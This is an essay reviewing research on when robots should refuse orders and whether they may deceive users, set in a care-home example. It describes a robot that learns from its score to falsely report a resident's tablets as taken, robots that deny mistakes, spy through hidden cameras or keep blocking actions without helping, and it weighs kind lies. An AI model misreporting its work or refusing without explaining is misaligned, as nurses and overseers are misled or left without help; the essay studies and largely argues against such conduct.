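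That difference is large, but each group had only 19 players, and trust fell by similar amounts in both on a longer questionnaire. The players also couldn't see the evacuation, so a false reason would presumably have worked just as well.

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people, mostly young and based in Ukraine, to rate robots in ten written scenarios. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 for robots that complied, 6.11 for those that refused with concern for people's safety, and 6.20 for those that refused but offered a safer alternative. Every request was clearly risky, so the survey can't show how people react when a robot refuses a harmless one.

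Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained simulated robots to choose between complying, refusing, asking for clarification and proposing an alternative. When they removed the last two options, harmful compliance with risky orders rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and the robots became much worse at telling when to refuse. These figures come from a simulator, and the researchers used their survey to set its rules for trust, so they are weak evidence about real users.

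### Refusing too rarely and too often

Current robot planners seem to obey too readily. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested models that turn instructions and camera images into plans, using 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline. Examples include a request for an object that isn't there, a request for "my favorite drink" when the robot doesn't know the user's tastes, and an instruction to put a keyboard inside a cup. The best model questioned or declined 39.0% of the instructions. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which is designed for robots, did so for only 16.5%.

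Better prompts raised that model's figure to 93.6%, so much of the problem may lie in how developers instruct the models. But a planner that refused everything would score 100% on this measure. The researchers generated the instructions automatically from an AI model's descriptions of the images, so some instructions may contain errors. The test mostly covers meaning, knowledge and ability, so a robot could do well on it and still deliver a second dose.

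Training data may explain part of this for robots that learn from examples. According to *HazardArena* (2026), standard collections of robot recordings mostly show successful tasks, so developers need separate examples of what to avoid. The paper's software generates these in simulation. In them, the robot starts the task, approaches the objects, then returns to a safe position before doing anything dangerous. A care-home robot trained only on such movements might drive to the medicine room and come back with nothing. It would also have to learn to explain itself, because otherwise the resident wouldn't know whether it had refused or broken down.

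A robot can also block every harmful order without helping the person reach their goal. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model a person who proposes actions and an assistant that can carry them out or block them. Only the assistant can tell which actions are harmful. It earns a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless one. They show that if a safe route to the goal exists, the person and the assistant will reach the goal when both follow their best strategies. But they also identify "safety traps", situations from which no safe action leads to the goal. In a safety trap, the person can keep proposing harmful actions, and the assistant can earn points forever by blocking them.

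This is a theoretical result, and it assumes that the surroundings never change and that the assistant always recognises harm, but such a trap could easily arise in a care home. Suppose the only corridor to a resident's room is flooded, and the nurse, who can't see the water, keeps sending the robot down it with the resident's tablets. The robot is right to refuse each time, but the resident still has no tablets. The robot should tell the nurse that it can't deliver them at all, so that she can find another way.

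## What counts as deception by a robot

The third requirement is that a robot must not deceive its users. If the care-home robot reports that a resident has taken her tablets when they are still in the dish, the nurse ends up with a false belief. The cause could be a smudged camera, a careless rule in the program, or a manufacturer that wants the charts to look complete. Definitions of deception differ on which of these cases count.

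### Intentions and false beliefs

On the standard definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, take a version of this from the philosopher Thomas Carson, who adds that deception, unlike lying, requires that the other person actually end up with a false belief.

This definition is awkward to apply to robots. Coeckelbergh argues in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* that present robots can't intend to deceive, because intention requires consciousness. Critics can look at the designers' intentions instead, but he thinks designers mostly just want people to communicate easily with the robot. Sorell and Draper also think deception requires intention, and they doubt that there is much of it in robotics. They argue that Paro, a furry robot seal that carers use to calm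 older people, can comfort someone without anybody intending them to think it is a real seal.

Sharkey and Sharkey look at deception from the side of the person deceived. If a resident falsely believes the robot cares about her, she has been deceived, whether or not anyone intended it. They point out that animals deceive each other without planning to. The viceroy butterfly is edible, but birds leave it alone because it has the markings of the monarch, which they recognise as inedible. People can also deceive without meaning to. Some carers give baby dolls to people with dementia to prompt memories and conversation. The dolls are ordinary children's toys, but some people come to believe their doll is a real baby and give up their own bed for it.

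Under this definition, a maker can't excuse a misleading robot by citing good intentions. But the definition also counts a great deal as deception, such as when a resident in a dim corridor mistakes the robot for a visitor partly because of its shape. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that some deceptions are harmless fun, and hold that deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. An engineer deciding what to forbid would therefore need a list of harms as well as their definition.

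### Norms and ulterior ends

Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell base their account of deception on the norms of conversation. As Danaher explains it in *Robot Betrayal*, people normally expect certain things of each other when they talk, such as being informative and staying on the subject. A speaker deceives by breaking these norms to serve an ulterior end, even if the words are true. Suppose the nurse asks whether the resident has taken her tablets and the robot answers "I delivered them at eight". If the purpose is to stop the nurse asking further, this is what Isaac and Bridewell call paltering, or distracting someone with an irrelevant truth. They also count bullshitting, or speaking with a reckless disregard for the truth, as deception.

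Danaher objects that robots can mislead people without speaking. On his definition, a robot deceives someone if:

1. it uses a signal, such as a sentence, a movement or part of its appearance;
2. the signal breaks the expectations people normally attach to signals of that kind, usually because it is false or misleading; and
3. this serves an ulterior end, which may belong to the robot or to somebody else.

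The third condition doesn't require the robot to have feelings, because even a simple algorithm is set up to produce a certain output. But it can be hard to find a purpose behind what a trained robot does. If the robot says "She has taken them" only because most of its training examples ended that way, the false report may serve nobody's purpose. It would then count as a mistake under Danaher's definition, although the nurse is just as badly misled.

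### A definition from causal models

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, avoid the question of what goes on inside a machine by defining belief and intention through behaviour alone. They use structural causal games, which are diagrams of what each agent observes, decides and gains, and they take their definition from earlier work by Ward and others. Agent S deceives agent T about a statement if:

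1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the statement, and it is false; and
3. S does not believe it.

An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement was false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for behaving as it does, meaning that it would be willing to behave differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

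Their example is a war game in which a weak player poses as a strong one, and the same numbers can describe the evening tablets. Suppose residents take their tablets on 90% of evenings. The robot can see the dish, and it reports either "taken" or "left". The nurse sees only the report, and either closes the job or goes to check. The robot earns 2 points if she closes the job and 1 point for an accurate report. On an evening when the tablets are still in the dish, its possible scores are:

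| Report | Nurse closes the job | Nurse goes to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" (true) | 3 | 1 |
| "Taken" (false) | 2 | 0 |

If the robot reports "taken", the nurse closes the job, and if it reports "left", the nurse checks. When the truth is "left", the true report therefore earns the robot 1 point and the false one earns 2, so a robot that learns from its score will report "taken" every evening. The nurse still does best to believe the report, since it is right nine times out of ten.

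All three conditions hold on the tenth evening. The nurse acts as she would if she had seen the resident swallow the tablets, and she would have acted differently if she had seen them in the dish. If she were going to close the job whatever the robot reported, it would earn 3 points for an honest report and only 2 for a false one, so it gives the false report to make her close the job. The robot also doesn't believe the report, because it would say the same thing whether or not it saw the tablets in the dish.

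Sahbane and colleagues turned this definition into a program that searches every possible situation for deception. It works for very small games, but they admit it might become intractable for realistic ones. The definition also leaves out false beliefs that don't affect anyone's decisions. If a resident thinks the robot is fond of her but would treat it exactly the same way if she knew it wasn't, then on this definition she doesn't believe it is fond of her.

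### What the deception is about

Danaher sorts deceptive signals by their subject. External state deception is a misleading signal about the world outside the robot, such as the false report about the tablets. In superficial state deception, a robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks, for example by sounding worried about a resident when nothing in it corresponds to worry. In hidden state deception, a signal conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot has. His example, from Kaminski and colleagues, is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording her.

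Critics often treat the last two types as one problem, "dishonest anthropomorphism", meaning the misuse of human-like features. Danaher separates them because either can occur without the other. A robot with useless glass eyes may have no hidden camera, and a robot that looks away while recording may have eyes that work. He thinks external state deception raises no special problem, since the rules for people who mislead others about the world should apply to robots too. People seem to care about the difference between the types. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) reports a survey in which people accepted a robot's lie about the outside world to spare someone pain, but not a lie about its own capabilities.

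For every type, Danaher wants people to ask whose ends the robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after Edmond Rostand's play. Cyrano writes love letters on behalf of the handsome Christian, and Roxane falls in love with a man who doesn't exist, one with Christian's face and Cyrano's words. The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog also asks whom the robot serves, in Stanford CIS's *These are the ways robots deceive us*. If the care-home robot asks a resident how she slept, she can't tell from the question whether it serves the nurse who is looking after her or a company that sells sleeping pills.

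Other classifications are based on how a robot misleads people. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) report in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* that an earlier model by Shim and Arkin separates a robot's behaviour from its appearance. This distinction is useful because a maker can correct misleading behaviour with a software update but may have to rebuild a misleading face. Shim and Arkin have also written about "other-oriented" deception, which is meant to help people.

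Babel and colleagues combine appearance and behaviour, and rank robots by how much they claim to be like a person:

| Level | What the robot claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A delivery robot with no speech or human features |
| 1 | Human likeness, while reminding people that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" |
| 2 | Human likeness and goals of its own | "I believe in you! Keep going!" |
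| 3 | A lasting self, with feelings or desires | "I will miss you if you die" |

Under the proposal, level 1 should be the standard for most uses. The scale helps designers notice what a robot's voice and face imply. But it doesn't measure honesty in general, because a plain box on wheels would stay at level 0 even if it secretly filmed residents and falsely reported every dose as taken. The proposal is also inconsistent about intention, since it defines deception as deliberate but says that designers can commit anthropomorphic deception unintentionally.

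### Five hard cases

Applying the definitions to the same five cases makes them easier to compare. In the first, the tablets are hidden under a napkin, and the robot mistakenly reports "taken" because its camera shows an empty dish. In the second, the robot says "done" as soon as the dish is on the table, without checking whether the resident takes the tablets. In the third, the maker has painted eyes on a robot that can't see. In the fourth, the robot looks away from a resident who is undressing while another camera records her. In the fifth, a company presents a humanoid as autonomous although a remote operator is steering it.

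| Case | Standard definition | Sharkey and Sharkey's definition | Isaac and Bridewell's definition | Danaher's definition | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sensor error | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Done" without checking | Only if someone meant to mislead | Yes | Yes, if it serves an ulterior end | Yes, if it serves an ulterior end | Only if the robot says it to influence the nurse |
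| Painted eyes | Only if the maker meant people to think it sees | Yes, if anyone thinks it sees | Not covered, as nobody speaks | Usually not | Not by the robot |
| Eyes averted, camera recording | Only if someone meant her to feel unobserved | Yes, if she feels unobserved | Not covered, as nobody speaks | Yes | Only if the aim was to influence what she does |
| Hidden remote operator | Yes, by the company | Yes, if people believe it | Only if the robot claims in words to be autonomous | Yes | Yes, by the company, if it aims to influence buyers |

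Danaher discusses both pairs of eyes himself. The other verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions, and some are debatable. Isaac and Bridewell's account, for instance, might be broad enough to cover body language.

The causal definition can identify the sensor error as an honest mistake. The robot would have reported "left" if it had seen the tablets, so it believes its own report. Only Sharkey and Sharkey's definition counts this as deception, since they agree with the philosopher Sissela Bok that a person who is mistaken can deceive without lying. It seems better to treat such a case as a failure of reliability, because engineers would fix it with a better camera or by having the robot look under the napkin, without needing to change what the robot is allowed to say.

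Most of the definitions understate the problem with a robot saying "done" without checking. Even if the resident has swallowed her tablets, the nurse wrongly believes that the robot looked. A programmer who assumed that residents take what they are handed did not intend to mislead anyone. The causal definition also excludes the report if it comes from a fixed rule, because a robot that would say "done" whatever effect it had isn't trying to influence anyone. But the nurse will chart the dose whether or not the report meets a definition of deception.

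Sharkey and Sharkey argue that developers and sellers should bear some of the blame for a harmful deception if they should have foreseen it, even if they didn't intend it. The third demand could use the same test, so that a robot must not give signals that its makers could foresee would mislead the people relying on it. Anyone who writes a rule that makes a robot say "done" can foresee that a nurse will take it as a report of something the robot has checked. The napkin case is much harder to foresee, at least until it has happened once.

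Whether the painted eyes deceive anyone depends on what else the robot does. Danaher says that the eyes alone shouldn't convince people that the robot can see, and that they should also check whether its gaze follows them or whether it can describe their clothes. This is reasonable advice for a visitor with time to experiment, but a resident with dementia can't be expected to follow it. Checking the robot's visible behaviour wouldn't help anyone in the case of the averted eyes, because that behaviour was designed to hide the camera. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a robot that closes its eyes and keeps watching through other cameras.

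### Humanoids with a person behind them

Hidden operators are already a practical problem. At a Tesla event on 10 October 2024, Optimus humanoids danced, served guests and chatted with them. Several news outlets later found that people had been controlling much of this remotely, according to a Japanese site that records companies' conduct, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (*テスラが人型ロボットOptimusの遠隔操作によるデモを自律動作であるかのように披露した*). Investors and analysts called the show misleading. Tesla's side and an executive at the chip company Nvidia replied that remote control also takes advanced technology and is a step towards autonomy. Both claims may be true, but they don't address the complaint, which was about how Tesla presented the robots.

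The American company 1X has been more open about NEO, a home humanoid it offered for $20,000 or $499 a month. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO could do only the most basic tasks alone, such as opening a door. For harder chores, a customer schedules a session in which a 1X employee in California steers the robot and sees and hears the home through it. 1X said this would happen only on request, and that the data would help NEO become autonomous. According to DonanımHaber's *MIT'ten çarpıcı rapor*, a Turkish summary of what it describes as an MIT report, hidden operators are common across the industry, and 1X differs mainly in admitting to using them.

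1X's disclosure means its buyers are not deceived about this, but other people may be. If a care home bought a NEO, the manager would know about the operator, but the residents might not.

Viewers of promotional videos often can't tell whether a person is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a little-known site, checked ten videos from six humanoid makers on 28 October 2026. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous. One was partly labelled, five gave no information about control, and the site couldn't check the last. These statements are only the makers' claims, and a robot in an unlabelled video may still have been autonomous. But a maker that doesn't disclose who is in control benefits when viewers assume the robot is autonomous.

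Qualia, a small robotics software company, recently posted a video of a humanoid washing dishes, with a caption about putting robots to work on real tasks. When people asked about it, the founder admitted that "The humanoid is not a real robot", according to Futurism's *Google DeepMind Partner Admits Its Video of a Humanoid Robot Is Fake*. Any deception in this case was the company's, because there was no robot to deceive anyone.

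In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, Hartzog (2015) argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, should take the lead on consumer robots. The FTC can act against a material statement, omission or practice that is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances" to the consumer's detriment. This test depends on the likely effect on the consumer, so it is closer to Sharkey and Sharkey's definition than to the standard one. Because it covers omissions, it could apply to a company that shows off a robot without disclosing that a person is steering it. Advertisers must also have evidence for their claims before they make them. Hartzog thinks this is especially important for robots, because films and books have prepared people to believe that robots can do more than they can.

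Hartzog says the law applies to designers, sellers and organisations that use robots to provide a service, which could include a care home. The robot can't be a defendant. This is obviously right for a remotely steered humanoid, because the robot makes no choices and the false belief comes from the way the company presents it. Learned behaviour is less straightforward. Sharkey and Sharkey mention an experiment by Floreano and colleagues in which robots evolved the ability to send each other deceptive signals, although nobody had programmed them to. Sharkey and Sharkey still hold people responsible, because people set up the conditions and the goal. Danaher is more willing to say that a sophisticated robot could have deceptive ends of its own.

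The simplest description of the care home case is that the robot can deceive and that people are responsible when it does. An engineer needs to be able to test the robot for misleading signals without first finding out who wanted them.

### The dispute over simulated feeling

Suppose the robot tells a resident every evening that it has missed her. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, would call this a trick, because it makes the resident think the relationship is mutual when it isn't. Danaher quotes her as allowing that simulated thinking might be real thinking, but insisting that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love".

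Danaher's reply rests on a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person can observe her own feelings directly, but nobody else's.
2. To judge whether someone else's feelings are genuine, she therefore has to rely mainly on how they behave.
3. Other evidence, such as whether they have a living body or a brain, doesn't outweigh behaviour that is complete and consistent.
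4. When people are unsure whom they owe moral duties to, they should err on the side of including too many.
5. So if a robot behaves completely and consistently as though it cares for someone, she is justified in treating its care as genuine.
6. A robot's show of feeling is therefore not deceptive merely because it comes from a robot.

The theory is about evidence, and Danaher leaves open what feelings ultimately are. In support of the third premise, he mentions people who lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like anyone else. Nobody dismisses their feelings after seeing a brain scan. He then imagines a person who behaves normally but turns out to have no brain tissue at all, and doubts that this would be a reason to dismiss her feelings.

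The second and third premises are weaker for robots than for people. A child's crying is good evidence of distress partly because there is no better explanation for it. If a robot says "I missed you" because a programmer told it to say so at eight o'clock, or because it learned to continue sentences the way people do, then there is another explanation, and the robot would have said the words whether or not it felt anything. Danaher's imaginary person without a brain is puzzling because nobody knows why she behaves as she does, but an engineer often knows a good deal about why a robot behaves as it does.

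The appeal to caution doesn't support his conclusion very well either. If people wrongly treat a robot as though it could suffer, they may waste some kindness on it. If a resident wrongly believes that a robot cares about her, she may confide in it, follow its advice or assume that it will get help when she is ill. Caution is therefore a reason to be kind to the robot but not to depend on it. Sharkey and Sharkey describe several harms from depending on robots, including relatives who visit less because they think the robot is meeting an older person's need for company.

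However, Danaher's requirements would rule out many current robots. A robot that says it has missed a resident and then ignores her chest pain does not provide complete or consistent care. He would call such affection incomplete or unsophisticated, and deceptive only if the robot's other behaviour contradicted it. But if a company adds "I missed you" to keep residents attached to a machine that can't look after them, this looks like a misleading signal with an ulterior purpose, which fits his definition of deception.

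Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel reach a conclusion similar to his for different reasons. According to Danaher, they think Turkle's charge relies on an outdated view that an emotion is an inner state and a smile is honest only if it matches that state. They think emotions help two parties coordinate, so a robot's smile is "true" if it helps them do this. They also argue that people respond to such signals immediately and automatically, without first forming a belief about the robot's mind, which would mean that they hold no false belief and are not deceived.

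Berzuk and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same automatic response. People are affected by a robot's gaze or voice even when they know it is a machine, much as they grow attached to characters in films, so telling them the facts may not protect them. Berzuk and colleagues cite a robot that got people to disclose intimate information by first revealing "secrets" of its own. If Damiano and Dumouchel are right that no false belief is involved, such a robot wouldn't be deceiving people, but it could still be manipulating them. A ban on deception would then not cover part of what worries Turkle.

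Some people know what the robot is and enjoy the pretence. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares technological illusions to stage magic. Sharkey and Sharkey summarise his view and agree that an audience can enjoy the show while knowing it is a trick, but they think this is less likely with young children or with older people whose cognition is impaired. If a care-home robot says "I missed you", it could deceive one resident even if another shares the joke.

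### Why hidden state deception can be betrayal

Danaher is far stricter about hidden state deception. He takes his account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations from thick ones. Thin relations, such as a purchase, involve limited duties that a contract can set out. Thick relations, such as those between friends or family, bring duties of loyalty and depend on a shared history and a sense of belonging, which Margalit calls their "glue". Betrayal dissolves the glue by giving one person good reason to rethink what the relation meant. It usually involves a third party, as when a husband has an affair.

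Danaher argues that a person can have a thick relation with a robot. Makers sell some robots as companions and carers, and a resident can form such a relation with a robot that shares her evenings and laughs at her jokes for a year. If she then learns that the robot was passing her conversations to an advertiser, she has to rethink all those evenings. A hidden camera on a lamp post would also have invaded her privacy, but she would not have confided in it. Danaher thinks this explains why spying through a companion robot is worse than ordinary digital spying and harder to excuse by appealing to other benefits. The maker can't claim the robot's loyalty, because the resident is the one who shared her life with the robot.

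He admits an irony in this argument. It works only if the robot's friendliness is genuine enough to create a thick relation, so people must accept that superficial signals aren't deceptive in themselves. If Turkle is right that the friendship was fake from the start, there was no thick relation for the robot to betray. Margalit himself suggests at one point that thick relations exist only between humans.

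But the charge of betrayal need not depend on ethical behaviourism. On Kelp and Simion's account, betrayal is a failure to meet a normative expectation, so it doesn't require friendship. Someone who thinks the robot feels nothing can still say that the company betrayed the resident, because it invited her trust through the robot and then used that trust against her. Danaher considers a legal version, in which robots or their makers would take on duties of loyalty like those a lawyer owes a client. He thinks it could work in some cases, but such duties now cover only a narrow range of professional relationships, and lawmakers would have to extend them.

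The legal version would also protect people who have no bond with the robot. Suppose the concealed camera films the nurse, a plumber who is in the building for an hour, and a resident who has bonded with the robot. On Danaher's account, the robot betrays the resident but may owe the other two little more than a contract requires, and the plumber has no contract. Yet his complaint about the camera is surely as good as the resident's, even if he has lost less by finding out.

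## Whether a robot may ever deceive its user

Few people would defend a robot that falsely tells a nurse that a resident has taken her tablets, but some roboticists and philosophers defend deceiving a person for her own good. A complete ban on deception would forbid both. Suppose a resident with advanced dementia asks a care-home robot when her husband, who died three years ago, will be home. If the robot tells her he is dead, she will grieve as though hearing it for the first time, forget it, and ask again tomorrow.

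### The case for permission

The truth causes this resident pain, and she won't remember it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, mentions the care of people with dementia in *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018). His other example is a search-and-rescue robot calming someone who is panicking. A person who runs the wrong way in a burning building may die, and a false "Help is close" might keep them still. Arkin points out that the intention in such cases is good and that the lie may help the person survive. But he doesn't conclude that robots should be able to lie, and says he wants to start a discussion.

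Arkin and Alan Wagner had earlier given robots the ability to deceive an enemy they were hiding from. They used interdependence theory, which describes how far each party's results depend on what the other does. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, quotes Arkin and colleagues as saying that deception is most warranted where interdependence and conflict are both greatest. This rule makes sense against an enemy, but in a care home it would support deceiving a resident who depends on the robot and refuses her treatment, when hers is the refusal that most needs to be heard.

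Isaac and Bridewell defend more ordinary lies. In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, they argue that an ulterior goal can be good enough to override a norm such as "be truthful". People compliment a colleague's haircut to show that they care about her, and this works whether or not they like the haircut. Isaac and Bridewell argue that robots will need similar tact to work closely with people. Isaac also gives the example of a murderer who asks a robot where his intended victim is. The robot could send him the wrong way if it is able to lie, but otherwise it can only stay silent.

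Play is the easiest case to defend. A robot that bluffs at cards deceives the other players, but they have agreed to a game in which everyone bluffs.

Bridewell adds that nobody is forced to believe what a robot says, because people judge a statement by its source and content. A customer listening to a car salesman can do this, but people who are panicking or have dementia may not be able to, so the argument is a poor defence of lying to them.

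### The case for a ban

Arkin himself notes that Kant considers lying wrong, whatever good it does. Sætra takes two further objections to deception from the philosopher Bernard Williams, which are that it breaks the other person's trust and that it manipulates them. Both apply to kind lies. If the robot tells the resident that her husband is on his way, it has decided for her what she will believe and perhaps what she will do, such as wait up for him by the front door.

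The people these lies are supposed to help are also the least able to notice them. A short-staffed care home could easily misuse a robot's permission to lie to people with dementia. "Your daughter is coming tomorrow" will quiet a lonely resident without anyone having to phone the daughter, and the resident may have forgotten the promise by the next day.

Sætra's main argument is that deception by robots could weaken trust among people. He thinks that most people expect others to tell the truth, and that repeated deception by robots will teach them to stop expecting it. This wariness could spread to human relationships because robots copy human signals. If residents learn that a robot's worried look is only a technique, they may also begin to doubt a carer's. He thinks even white lies do harm. If someone always tells his partner that her outfit looks good, she can't rely on his opinion when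 she needs an honest one.

Sætra also describes a much slower process, in which trust declines over generations because people who respond less to social cues are harder to fool and so do better. This is too speculative to guide robot design. The faster process is plausible, but Sætra argues for it without measuring it, and he calls for research on whether distrust of robots spreads to people. He also cites work by Levine and Schweitzer in which well-meant lies increased trust in certain games.

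Robots also differ from carers in that a maker can copy one policy into thousands of homes. Suppose a maker's rule for deciding when to lie wrongly permits a lie 1% of the time, and 5,000 robots each apply it once a day. Then 50 people a day are told a lie that even defenders of robot deception would reject. The maker can correct every robot overnight, which is much faster than retraining thousands of carers, but only after someone notices the fault, which is less likely when users don't know they were lied to.

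A policy used in thousands of homes is also hard to keep secret, and a reassuring lie works badly once people know about it. Suppose help really is close in 80% of emergencies, and a rescue robot always says so when it is true. If it also says so in a fraction *f* of the other cases, then someone who knows the policy should reason as follows:

P(help is close, given that the robot says so) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2*f*)

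| How often the robot says "Help is close" when it isn't | Chance that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 10% of the time | 98% |
| 50% of the time | 89% |
| Always | 80% |

If the robot always says that help is close, she learns nothing from hearing it, because she could have assumed an 80% chance without being told. The policy therefore fails to calm her even when help is on its way. Rare lies do much less damage, so this argument counts against a general permission to lie more than against a narrow exception.

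### Truthful alternatives

Defenders of kind lies can reply that carers and families already tell them, and that it would be cruel for a robot to announce a death every evening. This is a good objection to blunt honesty, but a robot could instead say "Tell me about him" or offer to fetch the photograph album. The resident would still believe that her husband is alive, but the robot would have neither caused nor reinforced that belief. If she keeps asking, the robot can call a carer.

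Isaac and Bridewell might call the album a form of paltering, since it distracts her from the question. That objection has some merit, but the distraction is far less risky than the lie. The robot may not be able to tell how much she remembers this evening. If she remembers the funeral, hearing that her husband is on his way could frighten her, while offering to look at photographs would do no harm.

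Truthful instructions may also be enough in a rescue. "Stay low and follow me to the stairs" can calm someone by giving her something to do. In some emergencies, every true answer may still make the panic worse, but these are probably rare.

The murderer's case is different because he has no right to know where his victim is, and a robot doesn't have to deserve his reliance. A ban on deceiving users could therefore allow this lie. However, a robot that lies to suspected murderers will sometimes mistake a worried brother for one and lie to him. If the robot is unsure, it would be safer to refuse to give out anyone's location and call for help, although Isaac is right that this may not save the victim.

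### What people accept

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024), the survey that Brewer Gillham reported, asked 498 people online to judge a robot's behaviour. Each person read one of three stories, one for each of Danaher's types of deception.

| Story | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Share who called it deceptive |
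|---|---|---|---|
| A robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | +22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| A cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a rented house | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| A shop robot that can't feel says it will be sore after lifting a couch | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

On average, people approved of the first lie, although most called it deceptive. Their ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so many must have disapproved. When the researchers asked how they would justify the robot's behaviour, 58% gave a common reason, such as preventing harm, for the first lie, compared with 24% for the filming and 27% for the complaint about soreness. In the filming story, about four in five people thought somebody besides the robot was being deceptive, usually the owner of the house. In each of the other stories, about three-quarters or more blamed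 nobody else.

These results can't show that people mind deception about the robot more than deception about the world, because each type had only one story and the stories differed in other ways. The first robot was trying to spare someone pain, while the second was invading someone's privacy. A robot that invented a storm to sell umbrellas would also be deceiving people about the world, and it might have scored as badly as the camera. The first story also favoured the lie by stating that the woman would ask again if the robot ignored her and that nobody could call her doctor every time, and by mentioning no alternative such as the photograph album.

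People who read about a lie may react differently from people who hear one. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025), in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, reviewed 16 studies in which robots deceived the participants themselves. Of the 2,663 participants, 1,565 came from a single study, and several of the other studies had fewer than 40. The studies measured such different things that Esposito and colleagues did not combine the results statistically.

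Trust fell in most of the studies that measured it. In one study of only 14 adults, a robot denied its mistake and blamed its human partner. Participants then gave it fewer tokens in a game that measured trust, and rated it less kind and responsible. Deception sometimes had benefits. Robots that claimed to be pleased to work with people, or to share their exercise preferences, got them to do more repetitions than a robot that made no such claims. In a study of 34 people with an average age of 69, a robot made a happy gesture even when they kept answering wrongly. They found the task less demanding but performed no better.

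People's reactions also depended on how the robot deceived them. When a robot playing rock-paper-scissors changed its gesture after seeing the other player's, people called it cheating. When it only announced the wrong winner, they more often thought it had malfunctioned. In another game, a robot secretly evened out the wins, and learning about this did not discourage players from playing again. The deception had done them very little harm, whereas a nurse deceived by a robot could chart a dose that nobody took.

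A playful trick can still reduce trust. For *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that teases people as Turkish ice cream sellers do, by holding out a cone and then pulling it away. Participants knew that the robot would hand them something but not that it would tease them. Each of the 90 people in the analysis experienced both a handover without tricks and one with five.

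The tricks made the handover more enjoyable and engaging, but people rated the robot less reliable, less transparent, less benevolent and less safe. The effect size was 0.45 for pleasure and 0.50 for both reliability and perceived safety, where 0.14 already counts as large. Perceived safety did not depend significantly on whether people managed to get the cone. The measures were mostly questionnaires, and participants met the robot only once, so a resident who knows the routine might come to trust it again. Until someone tests this, a care home has a reason not to use the same robot to tease residents and to bring them their medication.

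Researchers are still divided on what to do with such findings. The TED_HRI Workshop's *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026) aims to develop deceptive behaviour that is ethically acceptable and respects the autonomy of older people, patients and children. *Second call for Workshop on Towards Ethical Deception in HRI* (Rossi, 2026) announced two speakers with very different views on the subject, Kaoru Sumi and Robert Sparrow.

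### Why approval is not permission

In the survey by Rosero and colleagues, participants with an average age of 37 judged what a robot may say to an old woman with Alzheimer's, and on average they approved of a particular lie. Stine Johansen, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, took this to show that robots should be allowed to lie for the greater good in some cases. The survey doesn't support that conclusion, because the participants' approval can't replace the woman's consent.

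Approval can also depend on the wording of the question. In the study with the happy gesture, participants found it hard to judge general statements such as "The robot should always be honest in any circumstance". Their acceptance of deception rose slightly when the researchers described a specific setting, such as medicine or education, and said that the deception would only benefit people. But this wording assumed that the deception would help, which is often uncertain in a real home.

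Surveys still help show what people expect. If most people are appalled by secret filming, a maker can't claim that residents took it for granted. Many respondents don't regard a robot's talk of soreness as deceptive, which is relevant to whether such talk misleads them. The reasons people give for a lie can also suggest which exceptions are worth discussing with residents and families.

However, a designer who looks only at averages may miss the people who need the most protection. In one of the studies that Esposito and colleagues reviewed, 14 older people met a robot that displayed emotions. Most formed little attachment to it, but a few were strongly attached from the start and remained so.

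### Trust after a lie

Lying in an emergency would do less harm if the robot could then restore people's trust. Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) tested whether it could, using a driving simulator with 20 people in person and 341 online. A robot assistant falsely warned the drivers about police. Esposito and colleagues report that 45% of the people in person and 31% of those online complied. After the participants discovered the lie, the robot gave one of several kinds of apology or none, and trust fell in every group.

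Accounts conflict on the effect of one apology, which expressed regret without admitting to the lie. Esposito and colleagues write that it left trust lower than the other responses did, but the researchers' university announced that it had worked best. If the university is right, people may have taken the false warning for a malfunction. That would fit an earlier finding by Sebo and colleagues, as described by Webb and colleagues, that an apology can help when people blame a robot's error on incompetence. The robot would then have regained trust through a second deception, by concealing its lie.

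An emotional apology raises a similar problem. Esposito and colleagues classify it as deception about the robot's state, because the robot is pretending to have emotions. Such apologies also may not work well for humanlike robots. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that a humanlike robot that used apologies, denials or promises seemed to have less integrity than a machinelike one that did the same. After three breaches of trust, none of these methods fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity.

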